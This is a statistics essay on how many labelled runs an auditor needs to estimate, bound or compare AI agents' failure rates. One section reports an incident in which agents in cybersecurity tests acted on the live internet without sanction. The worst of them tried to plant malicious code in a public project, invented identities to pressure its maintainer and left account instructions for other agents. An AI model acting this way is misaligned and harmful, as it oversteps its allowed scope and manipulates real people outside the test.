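Collecting more labels doesn't reliably fix this, as *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) showed. When the true rate is 0.5%, the textbook interval's coverage drops from 94.5% with 591 results to 79.2% with 592. If exactly one result is a fail, the interval's upper end is just above 0.5% with 591 results and just below it with 592. About 15% of samples contain exactly one fail, so the extra result makes all of their intervals miss the true rate.

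Textbooks try to prevent this with rules of thumb, such as using the normal approximation only when the sample is expected to contain at least five fails and five passes. Brown and colleagues proved that coverage under this rule can still be as low as 87.5%, however large the sample gets. Requiring at least ten of each raises that minimum only to 92.6%.

The Wilson interval has weaknesses too. Brown and colleagues note that its coverage drops sharply when the true rate is very close to 0% or 100%. One fail in 100 labels gives a Wilson interval that starts at 0.18%. If the agent's true failure rate is 0.17%, about 16% of samples of 100 will contain at least one fail, and all of their intervals will lie entirely above the true rate. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026), which recommends Wilson intervals for agents that operate a computer, says coverage stays close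 to the stated level even with as few as three runs and a success rate near 0% or 100%. That seems too optimistic, because with three runs and a true failure rate of 6%, the interval contains the true rate only 83% of the time. Clopper–Pearson is the better choice for an auditor who needs guaranteed coverage for a very reliable agent, and its interval is only slightly wider.

### The defence of the normal approximation

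*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends the textbook interval for evaluations of language models. Miller treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of questions. By the central limit theorem, the average score over many independent questions is then approximately normally distributed around the population average, whatever the distribution of individual scores. The same formula works for partial credit and for pass-or-fail scores, and an evaluator can put the standard error in brackets below each score. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary unless the sampling or the statistic is complicated.

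Bowyer and colleagues don't dispute this for tests with thousands of questions. They object to using the same method on the small, expensive tests that have become common. They decline to name a sample size at which the normal approximation becomes safe, because it depends on the circumstances. Much of the disagreement is therefore about which tests people are running. An auditor who pays someone for 20 minutes of work per label is usually running a small test.

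The number of fails is a better guide than the number of labels to whether the textbook interval for a failure rate is accurate. With 50 fails in 1,000 runs, the textbook interval is 3.6% to 6.4% and the Wilson interval is 3.8% to 6.5%, a difference too small to change a decision. With 5 fails in 1,000 runs, the textbook interval is 0.1% to 0.9% and the Wilson interval is 0.2% to 1.2%, so the textbook interval understates the highest plausible rate by about a fifth.

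There seems to be no reason to use the textbook interval for pass-or-fail labels. The Wilson interval takes one line in standard software and gives practically the same answer where the normal approximation works. Some recent evaluations of agents have switched to it. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) uses Wilson intervals because its groups of tasks are fairly small and many of its rates are close to zero. For a calculation by hand, Brown and colleagues suggest the Agresti–Coull interval for samples above 40. At 95% confidence, this means adding two passes and two fails to the data and applying the textbook formula. For 4 fails in 100, it gives 1.3% to 10.3%.

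Miller also advises that new tests contain at least 1,000 questions, but this isn't a requirement for measuring one failure rate. He calculated that, under plausible assumptions, detecting a 3-point difference between two models 80% of the time takes 969 questions. For a single agent, 1,000 labels give a margin of about ±3.1 points if the failure rate is 50% and ±1.4 points if it is 5%.

All of these formulas assume that the runs are independent. If they aren't, the error can be much larger than the differences between methods. In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), intervals that accounted for trials sharing the same prompt and game were typically about four times as wide as Wilson intervals, which treat trials as independent.

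### How many labels a given margin takes

An auditor can work backwards from the precision they want. If E is the margin of error, half the width of the interval, then the textbook formula says

E = z√(p(1 − p)/n).

Squaring both sides and solving for n gives

n = z²p(1 − p)/E².

Estimating a failure rate of 20% with a margin of 5 percentage points takes 3.84 × 0.2 × 0.8/0.05², or 246 labels. The table rounds up to whole labels, and dashes mark margins wider than the failure rate.

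| True failure rate | ±5 points | ±2 points | ±1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 385 | 2,401 | 9,604 |
| 20% | 246 | 1,537 | 6,147 |
| 10% | 139 | 865 | 3,458 |
| 5% | 73 | 457 | 1,825 |
| 2% | – | 189 | 753 |
| 1% | – | – | 381 |

Measuring a failure rate to within a few points does take hundreds of labels. At 20 minutes a run, one person would need 152 hours, or about four working weeks, to label 457 runs. Measuring the rate to within one point takes thousands of labels for most agents, unless failures are already rare.

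The formula requires the failure rate, which the auditor doesn't know yet. Assuming 50% is cautious, since p(1 − p) is largest there, but for a fairly reliable agent it can mean labeling many more runs than necessary. A developer who has already tuned the agent will usually have a rough idea of the rate, and a small pilot sample can also provide one. Guessing too high is safer than guessing too low, as long as the guess stays below 50%. For example, an auditor who plans for a 5% rate and labels 457 runs will get a margin of ±2.5 points instead of ±2 if 8% of the runs fail.

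The planning formula gives too few labels when fails are scarce, because it relies on the normal approximation. Anglin calculated sample sizes using the Agresti–Coull interval. For a margin of 5 percentage points, she got 245 labels at an error rate of 20%, almost exactly what the formula gives. She got 145 at 10%, compared with the formula's 139, and 93 at 5%, compared with 73. An auditor who expects fewer than about ten fails should add about a quarter to the planned number, or compute the expected Wilson interval directly.

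The auditor also has to choose the number of labels in advance, because stopping when the result looks good invalidates the interval. Sequential tests allow for checking the results repeatedly, but they use different formulas.

### Why low rates need more labels than they seem to

Reliable agents are harder to measure than they appear from that table. The number of labels in each column falls as failures get rarer, but a margin of 5 points means something different at each failure rate. At a rate of 50%, the margin gives a range of 45% to 55%. At 5%, the range is 0% to 10%, which includes both an agent that never fails and one that fails one run in ten.

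For most decisions about a reliable agent, relative error matters more than absolute error. Suppose a company's agent handles 10,000 requests a month. If its failure rate is 3% and the auditor reports 1%, the company will plan for 100 failures and get 300. With a failure rate of 50%, the same 2-point error would mean planning for 4,800 failures and getting 5,000, a difference hardly anyone would notice.

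Dividing the margin by the rate gives the relative margin:

E/p = z√((1 − p)/(np)).

The auditor should expect to see np fails. When p is small, 1 − p is close to 1, so the relative margin is roughly 1.96 divided by the square root of np. Measuring a low failure rate to within half its value therefore takes about 15 fails, while measuring it to within a quarter takes about 61, and to within a tenth about 384. The passes add almost nothing except to show how many runs it took to find those fails.

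| True failure rate | Within half of the rate | Within a quarter | Within a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 62 | 246 | 1,537 |
| 10% | 139 | 554 | 3,458 |
| 5% | 292 | 1,168 | 7,299 |
| 1% | 1,522 | 6,085 | 38,031 |

When the margin of error is set as a fraction of the failure rate, rarer failures require more labels. Measuring a 1% failure rate to within a quarter of its value takes about 2,000 hours of reading, or one person's working year. In the running example of four fails in 100 runs, the margin is nearly 100% of the estimated rate.

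Auditors also don't always need relative precision. If a company will release an agent as long as it fails less than 10% of the time, the decision is the same whether the rate is 1% or 2%. If the agent fails 40 of 100 runs, the Wilson interval is wide, at 31% to 50%, but it is entirely above 10%, which is enough reason not to release the agent. The number of labels should depend on the decision. If a team can't say what it would do differently at 4% and at 8%, it doesn't need the extra labels to tell those rates apart.

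### What a prior adds, and how it misleads

When labels are few, previous knowledge looks like an attractive way to stretch them. The mathematics of the Beta distribution makes this easy. If the auditor's prior is Beta(a, b), then after k fails in n runs the posterior is

Beta(a + k, b + n − k).

A Beta(a, b) prior counts as a + b extra labels, of which a are fails. The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), adds one imaginary fail and one imaginary pass, so 4 real fails in 100 labels give a posterior mean of 5/102, or 4.9%.

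Suppose a team has audited earlier versions of its agent and found failure rates around 5%. It expresses this as a Beta(2, 38) prior, which is equivalent to 40 labels with two fails. The team then labels 20 runs of the new version and finds no fails. With this prior, the interval is 0.4% to 9.1%, a little over half as wide as the 0.1% to 16.1% that a uniform prior would give from the same seven hours of reading.

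The gain is real only if the new version resembles the old ones. If an update has broken something and the agent now fails 20% of the time, a typical sample of 20 runs will contain four fails. With the uniform prior, the interval is 8.2% to 41.9%, which is wide but includes the true rate. With the team's prior, the estimate is 10% and the interval is 3.8% to 18.7%, which excludes the true rate. The 40 imaginary labels outweigh the 20 real ones in the situation where the team most needs the audit. With 40 fails in 200 labeled runs, the estimate rises to 17.5%, so the prior still pulls it down, but much less.

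Even priors meant to be neutral affect the answer when there is little data. Brown and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval or one based on the Jeffreys prior, Beta(½, ½), for samples of 40 or fewer. For 0 fails in 20, the Jeffreys prior puts the upper end at 11.7%, compared with 16.1% for the uniform prior. Both priors are defensible, and the difference of more than four points comes entirely from the assumptions made, before anyone read a run, about which failure rates were likely.

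Bowyer and colleagues use the uniform prior throughout because they want the labels to determine the interval. In their main experiment they also drew the true rates uniformly, so the prior matched the simulated rates, which favours the Bayesian method. They then tested true rates clustered around 17%, 50% and 83% while keeping the uniform prior. In small samples the Bayesian intervals were too wide, which wastes information but rarely misleads anyone, and the problem disappeared fairly quickly as the samples grew.

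In an audit that outsiders will read, the team should report the Wilson or uniform-prior interval and separately give any interval based on its own expectations, with the prior stated. Otherwise readers can't tell how much of the reassurance comes from the labels rather than the team's expectations.

### A real count: 10 runs in 122

*Incident Report* (August 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced AI models for the British government, describes 122 runs in which agents tried to solve cybersecurity challenges on simulated networks. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations. In the worst of these, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to pressure the maintainer into approving it.

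Ten of 122 runs is 8.2%, with a 95% Wilson interval of 4.5% to 14.4%. The textbook interval would be 3.3% to 13.1%. AISI catalogued 19 actions, but dividing 19 by 122 would not give a failure rate, since several actions happened in the same run. To measure a rate of about 8% to within 2 percentage points, AISI would need roughly 700 runs, nearly six times as many. Each run under the same conditions would risk another attack on someone outside the test.

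Those conditions were unusual. AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. Some misconfigured prompts led the agent to conclude wrongly that it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond the intended task. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. Nobody had told the agents not to use the internet in this way. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is under other conditions. The interval doesn't help with that, because it only describes what might happen in more runs of the same test.

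The 8.2% isn't the failure rate of any one model either, because AISI tested seven models on two simulated networks. Nine of the 10 affected runs involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, and one involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The counts are too small to give a precise failure rate for each model, but they are very different.

| Model | Runs with unsanctioned action | Share | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
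| Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 | 20.9% | 11.4% to 35.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 | 2.9% | 0.5% to 14.5% |
| The other five models together | 0 of 44 | 0% | 0% to 8.0% |

If AISI had run Mythos 5 twice as often, the overall rate would probably have been higher even if no agent had behaved differently. For someone deciding whether to use Mythos 5 under similar conditions, its own 43 runs are a better guide than the overall rate, although they give a wider interval.

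Even the intervals in the table are probably too narrow. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate and instructions for reusing its accounts, which later agents found and used. The runs were therefore not independent, and 122 of them carry less information than the formula assumes.

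## Deciding whether a failure rate is low enough, or has fallen

Suppose again that a company will release an agent only if it fails less than 10% of the time. The number of labels needed to show whether an agent meets that limit depends mostly on how far its failure rate is from 10%. In a test of 61 runs that allows up to two failures, an agent with a true failure rate of 2% has an 88% chance of passing, while an agent with a rate of 10% has only a 5% chance. Estimating the 2% rate to within one percentage point would take 753 labels. But if the agent fails 9% of the time, the auditor needs about 5,400 labels for an 80% chance of showing that its rate is below 10%.

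### Clean runs and the zero-failure rule

The simplest test passes an agent only if every run in the sample is clean. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The auditor wants an agent at the limit to have only a small chance, α, of passing, so n must be large enough that (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ α. Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

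n ≥ ln α / ln(1 − p).

For 95% confidence, α is 0.05.

| Limit on the failure rate | Clean runs needed at 95% confidence | At 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 2% | 149 | 228 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

The 95% column repeats the numbers of runs a developer needs for a 95% chance of seeing a failure mode, because the calculation is the same. At 20 minutes a run, checking a limit of 5% takes 20 hours of reading, 1% takes 100 hours and 0.1% takes about 1,000 hours. Limits far below 0.1% need other methods.

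At 95% confidence, the number of clean runs needed, n, is roughly 3/p, because ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Equivalently, the upper confidence limit after n clean runs is about 3/n, which is known as the "rule of three". For 100 clean runs, the rule gives 3% and the exact limit is 2.95%. For 20 clean runs, it gives 15% and the exact limit is 13.9%. The Clopper–Pearson interval for the same 20 runs ended at 16.8% because it splits the 5% chance of error between its two ends, while an auditor who wants only an upper limit can assign all 5% to that limit.

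*Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (Ning, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) builds this rule into the Discovery Certification Protocol, an audit for AI research agents. After an agent runs a series of experiments and reports a result, the auditor gives fresh agents the same starting information, but not the experimental findings, and counts how many reach the same score. Each one that does counts against the claim, as a fail counts against an agent in an ordinary audit. The protocol requires the upper limit on the rate of such matches to be no more than 5% at 99% confidence, which takes 90 attempts if none match. Each of the paper's main audits found no matches in 96 attempts, giving an upper limit of 4.68%.

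A clean record means little if the test could not have detected a failure. Ning and colleagues therefore ran 45 control attempts in each of these audits. In some audits the control agents received the solution and only had to submit it, and in others they only had to copy a marker from one file to another. All 45 succeeded. An auditor of ordinary runs could similarly mix runs known to have failed into the reviewers' pile and check that the reviewers catch them.

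The upper limit applies to a single run, and the chance of at least one failure grows with every further run. For tasks with several stages, the risk over many attempts depends on whether the agent keeps its progress after a setback. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) studied tests of dangerous capabilities, where evaluators hope that the agent won't complete the task. The evaluators split the task into milestones, start the agent at each one and record whether it gets through. Suppose there are four milestones and the agent gets through none of them in ten attempts at each. If every setback sends the agent back to the beginning, evaluators can conclude, at 97.5% confidence, that it has at most a 1% chance of completing the task within 169 attempts at single milestones. If the agent keeps its progress, they can conclude this for only 10 attempts.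 Both figures assume that the agent does no better in use than from the prepared starting points.

### The cost of allowing no failures

Zero-failure tests need the fewest labels for a given limit, but they often reject agents whose failure rate is below the limit. If the limit is 1% and an agent's true failure rate is 0.5%, the chance of 299 clean runs is 0.995²⁹⁹, or 22%, so the agent fails the test 78% of the time. Ning and colleagues point out the same effect in their protocol, which has a 5% limit. An agent that could reproduce a result in 1% of attempts would have only a 38% chance of never doing so in 96 attempts.

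Allowing some fails makes the test fairer to good agents, at the price of a larger sample. With one fail allowed, the auditor needs the smallest n for which

(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05,

which is 473 for a limit of 1%. The first term is the chance of no fails and the second is the chance of exactly one.

| Fails allowed | Labels needed for a 1% limit | Chance that a 0.5% agent passes | Chance that a 0.1% agent passes |
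|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 39% | 97% |
| 12 | about 1,940 | 82% | over 99.9% |

Allowing one or two fails is worth the extra labels when the agent's failure rate is far below the limit. When the rate is half the limit, it helps only a little, and raising the agent's chance of passing above 80% takes more than six times as many labels as the zero-failure test.

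The auditor has to choose the number of fails allowed before seeing any results. Suppose an auditor plans 299 runs with no fails allowed, finds one fail, and then extends the sample to 473 runs with one fail allowed. Each test is valid on its own, but the extension gives an agent with a 1% failure rate a second way to pass, which raises its chance of passing from 5% to 7.6%. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues note more generally that a rule chosen after seeing responses needs its own calibration.

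Retesting an agent after it fails gives it another chance to pass by luck. If a team draws a fresh 299 runs for each test without changing the agent, an agent that fails 1% of the time has a 22% chance of passing at least one of five tests. Ning and colleagues guard against this by giving each audit a share of a fixed error budget. An audit uses up its share even if it fails or never finishes. A company that reports a clean test should also report how many tests came before it.

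### Acceptance sampling

Manufacturers use acceptance sampling to decide whether to accept a batch of goods after inspecting only some of them. The method sets two failure rates. The test should nearly always accept a batch at or below the lower rate and nearly always reject one at or above the upper rate. The producer's risk is the chance of rejecting a batch at the lower rate, and the consumer's risk is the chance of accepting one at the upper rate. A single-sample plan sets a sample size n and a limit c, and the inspector accepts the batch if at most c of the n items fail.

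Suppose a company wants to release an agent that fails 5% of the time but not one that fails 10% of the time, and accepts a 5% risk of each mistake. The smallest plan that meets both requirements uses 298 labels and allows up to 21 fails. An operating characteristic curve plots a plan's chance of acceptance against the true failure rate, according to *Quality Control and Structural Reliability* (2025), which applies the method to building materials. The table gives some points on the curves for this plan and for the zero-failure test with the same 10% limit.

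| True failure rate | Accepted by 298 labels, 21 fails allowed | Accepted by 29 labels, no fails allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | over 99.9% | 41% |
| 5% | 95% | 23% |
| 7% | 57% | 12% |
| 8% | 32% | 9% |
| 10% | 5% | 5% |

The two tests protect the public equally well against an agent that fails 10% of the time. The extra 269 labels benefit the developer, because an agent that fails 5% of the time would usually fail the smaller test. If the agent's failure rate is between 5% and 10%, the larger test's result depends a lot on luck, which is tolerable only if the company doesn't much mind whether such an agent passes.

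In *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024) applied acceptance sampling to a similar task, in which experts check a sample of other people's labels for mistakes. They found that it could take up to 50% fewer checks than estimating the error rate with a confidence interval, but the saving depends on the settings and can disappear. On a set of movie reviews in which 2% of the labels were wrong, a strict single-sample plan took 682 checks, while a confidence interval of ±1 percentage point took at least 992. Under more relaxed settings, the plan took 305 checks, while an interval of ±2 points could take as few as 260.

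Klie and colleagues also write that the error rate of an accepted batch is below the lower limit "with a chance of β", where β is the consumer's risk. That is a misreading, because acceptance means only that a batch at the upper limit would probably have failed the test. It doesn't give the probability that the accepted batch is good, which also depends on how many bad batches arrive.

*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) analyses a release gate for language-model systems that uses test scores to predict whether a change will help real users. The gate can err by shipping a change it should have dropped or dropping one it should have shipped. When test scores explained 60% of the variation in real effects and both error rates had to stay below 5%, the gate shipped 7% of simulated changes, dropped 2.5% and left about 90% undecided. With the error limits loosened to 20%, it shipped 26%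 and dropped 13%. Strict error limits can therefore leave most changes to be decided on other evidence.

### Wald's sequential test

A plan with a fixed sample size wastes labels when the answer is obvious early. If the first ten of 298 runs all fail, the other 288 don't need labels. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, from the 1940s, updates a score after each label and stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough to decide either way.

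The test uses the same two failure rates, here 5% and 10%. After each label, it compares how likely that result would be at each rate:

- a fail adds ln(0.10/0.05), or 0.693, to the score
- a pass adds ln(0.90/0.95), or −0.054.

A fail is twice as likely from the worse agent, so it raises the score a lot. It takes about 13 passes to cancel one fail, because a pass is only slightly more likely from the better agent. If the risk of each mistake is 5%, the auditor rejects the agent when the score reaches ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.94, and accepts it when the score falls to −2.94.

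Suppose the 12th and 40th runs are fails and all the others pass.

| After run | Fails so far | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0 | −0.59 |
| 12 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 39 | 1 | −1.36 |
| 40 | 2 | −0.67 |
| 60 | 2 | −1.75 |
| 83 | 2 | −2.99 |

The auditor accepts the agent after 83 labels. With no failures, they would have accepted it after 55. If five of the first 14 runs had failed, the auditor would have rejected the agent by then.

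Wald's formulas give an average of about 159 labels if the agent fails 5% of the time and 128 if it fails 10% of the time, compared with 298 for the fixed plan. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) adapts the test to agents and works through an example in which an agent should pass 90% of its runs and the tester wants to catch a drop to 80%. It reports averages of 52 runs for an agent that still passes 90% and 34 for one that has dropped to 80%, but its own formulas give about 54 for both. A fixed-size test with the same error rates needs about 100 runs, so 54 is still a reduction of nearly half.

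An individual sequential test can need many more checks than the average, particularly when the true rate lies between the two chosen rates. Klie and colleagues recommend capping the number of checks and using the single-sample rule if the test reaches the cap. On the movie reviews, their relaxed sequential plan averaged 155 checks with a cap and 620 without one, twice as many as the single-sample plan. Wald's formula predicts only about 110 for that case, so the 620 may be due more to how they calculated the stopping boundaries than to the test itself. Sequential testing saved many checks when the error rate was far from the limits. Their strict plan needed an average of 92 checks to reject a set of news sentences with 6.4% errors, while the single-sample plan needed 585.

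Stopping early gives a poorer estimate of the failure rate. In the example, 2 of 83 runs failed, or 2.4%, but the auditor stopped because the results looked good, so the observed rate tends to be too low for accepted agents. An auditor who needs both a decision and a failure rate should use either a fixed sample or an interval designed for early stopping.

### Checking the results after every label

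Auditors often look at results as they come in, without planning a sequential test. Bhardwaj proposes three verdicts for an agent, which make this tempting. An agent passes if the whole confidence interval for its failure rate is below the limit, fails if the whole interval is above it, and is otherwise inconclusive. With a limit of 15% and an observed failure rate of 10%, the verdict is inconclusive at 50 and 100 runs, but a pass at 200. Reporting "inconclusive" is better than forcing a verdict from too few labels. But an auditor who labels more runs after each inconclusive result, and stops at the first pass, no longer has a 95% guarantee.

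Suppose an agent fails exactly 10% of the time, and an auditor wants to show that it fails less often than that. The auditor computes the one-sided 95% upper limit after every label and stops as soon as it drops below 10%. This can first happen after 29 runs with no fails, which a 10% agent produces 4.7% of the time. It can also happen at one fail in 46 runs, two in 61, and so on. Each extra chance to stop raises the probability of wrongly passing the agent, which reaches 7.2% by run 46, 9.0% by run 61 and 12.4% by run 103, and approaches 100% if the auditor keeps labelling indefinitely. Computing the limit only once, at run 103, would have kept that probability below 5%.

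Anytime-valid methods repair this by counting evidence in a way that allows for every look at once. One way to understand them is as a series of bets against the claim that the agent fails at least 10% of the time. The auditor starts with $1. A pass multiplies the money by 0.95/0.90, or 1.056, and a fail multiplies it by 0.05/0.10, or one half. If the agent really fails 10% of the time, the average multiplier is

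0.9 × 1.056 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 1,

so the money doesn't grow on average, and if the agent is worse than that, it shrinks. A theorem called Ville's inequality then says that the chance of *ever* reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20. The auditor can check the total after every label, stop whenever they like, and declare the rate below 10% if the money ever reaches $20.

With no fails, these bets take 56 runs to reach $20, while the zero-failure rule needs 29 runs. A bolder auditor could multiply the money by 1/0.9 after each pass and lose everything at the first fail. That reaches $20 after 29 clean runs, so the zero-failure rule is the all-or-nothing version of this bet. The more cautious bets can still reach $20 after a fail. In the sequence with fails at runs 12 and 40, they do so at run 84, one run later than Wald's test stopped. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) gives the exact connection between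 these methods and Wald's test, and shows that they perform as well as Wald's test when the alternative rate is known and the bets are tuned to it.

An auditor can bet against each possible failure rate and keep only the rates whose bets haven't yet won enough to reject them. This produces a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that all contain the true rate with at least 95% probability. At any one sample size, the interval is wider than an ordinary confidence interval, so an auditor who plans to look only once should use the ordinary kind.

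Researchers are now building these methods into tests of AI systems. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) recommends auditing a random sample of runs and monitoring the results with a confidence sequence, but does not test the protocol on real agents. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) uses bets to decide when to stop looking for new failure modes, which is a formal version of the developer's informal stopping rule. *E-valuator* (2025) applies the same kind of guarantee within a single run, so software can check an agent after each step while limiting the overall chance of a false alarm.

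### Comparing two versions

A team that has changed its agent wants to know whether the failure rate has fallen. If it labels separate random samples from the old and new versions, both rates are uncertain, and the uncertainty of the difference combines the two. Write p₁ and p₂ for the two true failure rates and p̄ for their average. To have an 80% chance (the test's "power") of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each version needs about

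n = (1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)))² / (p₁ − p₂)²

labels. For a fall from 10% to 5%, that is 435 labels per version, or 870 in total and 290 hours of reading.

| Change in the failure rate | Labels per version |
|---|---|
| 40% to 20% | 82 |
| 20% to 10% | 199 |
| 10% to 5% | 435 |
| 5% to 2.5% | 906 |
| 2% to 1% | 2,319 |

In each row the failure rate falls by half, and each fall is harder to detect than the one before. This fits Anthropic's advice that small tests are enough only while changes to an agent have large effects. Small improvements are even harder to detect, and a fall from 10% to 8% takes about 3,200 labels per version.

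With 100 labels per version, the team has only about a one-in-four chance of detecting a fall from 10% to 5%, so a non-significant result does not show that the failure rate stayed the same. When the result is significant, the measured fall tends to be larger than the real one, because at rates like these a difference usually has to be 7 points or more to be significant. A team that announces only its significant results will therefore claim bigger improvements than it made.

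Teams also sometimes use too strict a test, concluding that nothing has changed if the two versions' separate intervals overlap. With 40 fails in 400 runs of the old version and 24 in 400 of the new one, the Wilson intervals overlap, at 7.4% to 13.3% and 4.1% to 8.8%, but the textbook 95% interval for the difference is 0.2 to 7.8 points, which excludes zero.

For small samples, Bowyer and colleagues found that the textbook interval for a difference contained the true value far less often than it should, while Fisher's exact test was too conservative. They recommend drawing random values from the two Beta posteriors and subtracting one from the other, which also gives the probability that one version is better. With uniform priors, if the old version fails 10 times in 100 and the new one 5 times in 100, there is about a 90% chance that the new version's failure rate is lower. A team choosing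 between two versions that cost the same may reasonably act on that, even though the improvement isn't statistically significant.

### Running both versions on the same tasks

The team can often use fewer labels by running both versions on the same tasks. If each version gets its own random sample, one may get more hard tasks by chance. Using the same tasks for both removes that source of error.

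Only the discordant pairs, the tasks on which one version passes and the other fails, help to show which version is better. McNemar's test compares the number of tasks that the new version fixed with the number it broke. The number of tasks needed to detect a fall from 10% to 5% depends on how often the versions disagree.

| Tasks the new version fixes | Tasks it breaks | Tasks needed |
|---|---|---|
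| 5% | 0% | 155 |
| 6.5% | 1.5% | 249 |
| 9.5% | 4.5% | 437 |

In the last row, the two versions fail independently, and pairing does not reduce the number of tasks needed. In the first row, the new version never fails a task that the old one passed, and the team needs just over a third as many tasks. Each task still needs two labels, one for each version, unless the team already has valid labels for the old version on those tasks.

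*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) measured how much pairing reduces the number of questions needed to compare two language models, using 40 pairs of models on a public leaderboard. The formula for independent samples required a median of 2.15 times as many questions as the paired test, with a range from 1.33 to 5.39. This matched the textbook prediction of 1/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the two models' results. Pairing may well help less with agents, because an agent can pass a task once and fail it the next time by chance. Two versions, or even two runs of the same version, will therefore often disagree on tasks of medium difficulty. If every task has the same 10% chance of failure, testing both versions on the same tasks doesn't help at all.

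How often the two versions disagree also affects how small a difference a test of a given size can detect. In *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), two methods of choosing video frames gave different results on 35 of 200 questions (17.5%), with 18 in favour of one method and 17 in favour of the other. With that much disagreement, the test could reliably detect only differences of 8.3 percentage points or more. When two methods disagree on 5% of the questions, a test with the same 200 questions can detect a difference of about 4.4 points.

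A rough check is to count the discordant pairs. *Qistas* (2026), a protocol for testing language models for unfair treatment, calculates that about 30 discordant pairs are needed to detect an imbalance with 80% power if three-quarters of them favour one side. A test with 50 pairs reaches that number only if at least 60% of them are discordant. If two versions of a fairly reliable agent disagree on 8% of tasks, getting 30 discordant pairs takes about 375 tasks.

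Sometimes the team doesn't expect an improvement and only wants to show that a cheaper or faster version is no worse. It then has to choose a margin, such as 2 points, and show that any increase in the failure rate is smaller than that. A formula in *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) gives the number of shared tasks as

n = ((1.645 + 0.842)√d / m)²,

where d is the share of tasks on which the versions disagree and m is the margin. If the versions are in fact equally good and disagree on 8% of tasks, a 2-point margin takes 1,237 tasks. With separate samples and a failure rate of 10%, it takes 2,783 labels per version. The paper presents the formula as a test that the two versions are equivalent in both directions, but for that purpose it gives only 60% power, not the intended 80%. Replacing 0.842 with 1.282 corrects this and raises the paired figure to 1,713 tasks.

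## Repeated runs, related tasks and reviewers who disagree

The sample sizes given so far assume that every run is independent of the others and every label is correct. Usually neither assumption holds. 500 labels may carry only as much information as 91 independent ones, and a reviewer who is right about 95% of the time can make a 2% failure rate look like 6.7%. People who want a few hundred labels and people who want thousands disagree partly about how much information each label provides.

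Labels can depend on each other for several reasons. An agent that fails a task once is more likely to fail it again, so repeated runs of one task tend to have the same result. Tasks may also share a source, such as a website or a code repository, and an agent that can't handle that source will fail many of them. Labels from one reviewer also reflect that reviewer's strictness and blind spots. The same mathematics applies to all of these cases.

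### The design effect

Suppose an auditor picks T tasks at random and runs the agent m times on each. Each result has variance σ² = p(1 − p), as before. If two runs of the same task have correlation ρ, their covariance is ρσ². The sum of the m results for one task then has variance

mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ² = mσ²(1 + (m − 1)ρ).

Dividing by m² gives the variance of the task's average, and averaging over T independent tasks divides it again by T:

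variance of the estimated failure rate = (σ²/Tm) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

The first factor is the usual variance for Tm independent runs. The second factor, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, is the design effect. Dividing the number of labels by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent labels that would give the same precision. For 50 tasks with ten runs each and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, so the 500 labels give about the same precision as 91 independent labels.

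An agent that fails 60% of the time on a third of its tasks, and never on the rest, has exactly this correlation. Its overall failure rate is 20%. For the 500 runs, the usual formula gives a standard error of 1.8 percentage points, but the true standard error is 4.2 points. A 95% interval based on the usual formula would contain the true failure rate only about 60% of the time.

| Runs of each of 50 tasks | Labels | Worth if ρ = 0.2 | Worth if ρ = 0.5 | Worth if ρ = 0.8 |
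|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 100 | 83 | 67 | 56 |
| 5 | 250 | 139 | 83 | 60 |
| 10 | 500 | 179 | 91 | 61 |
| 100 | 5,000 | 240 | 99 | 62 |

Repeating the tasks can't raise the effective sample size above T/ρ, which is 100 for 50 tasks and a correlation of 0.5. Labelling 500 different tasks once each would take the same 167 hours and give an effective sample size of 500.

Runs without failures are also weaker evidence when they aren't independent. Showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 1% takes 299 independent runs with no failures. An auditor might instead run 30 tasks ten times each. If the agent always fails on 1% of tasks and never on the others, the chance that all 300 runs pass is 0.99³⁰, or 74%, compared with about 5% for independent runs. In this worst case, 300 passes provide only as much evidence as 30 independent ones, and the upper limit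 on the failure rate is 9.5%.

### Clustered standard errors

An auditor who has already collected repeated runs can estimate the dependence from the results. Miller recommends clustered standard errors for this. When every task has the same number of runs, the calculation is short. If kₜ is the number of fails on task t and N is the total number of runs, then

clustered standard error = √(Σ(kₜ − mp̂)²) / N.

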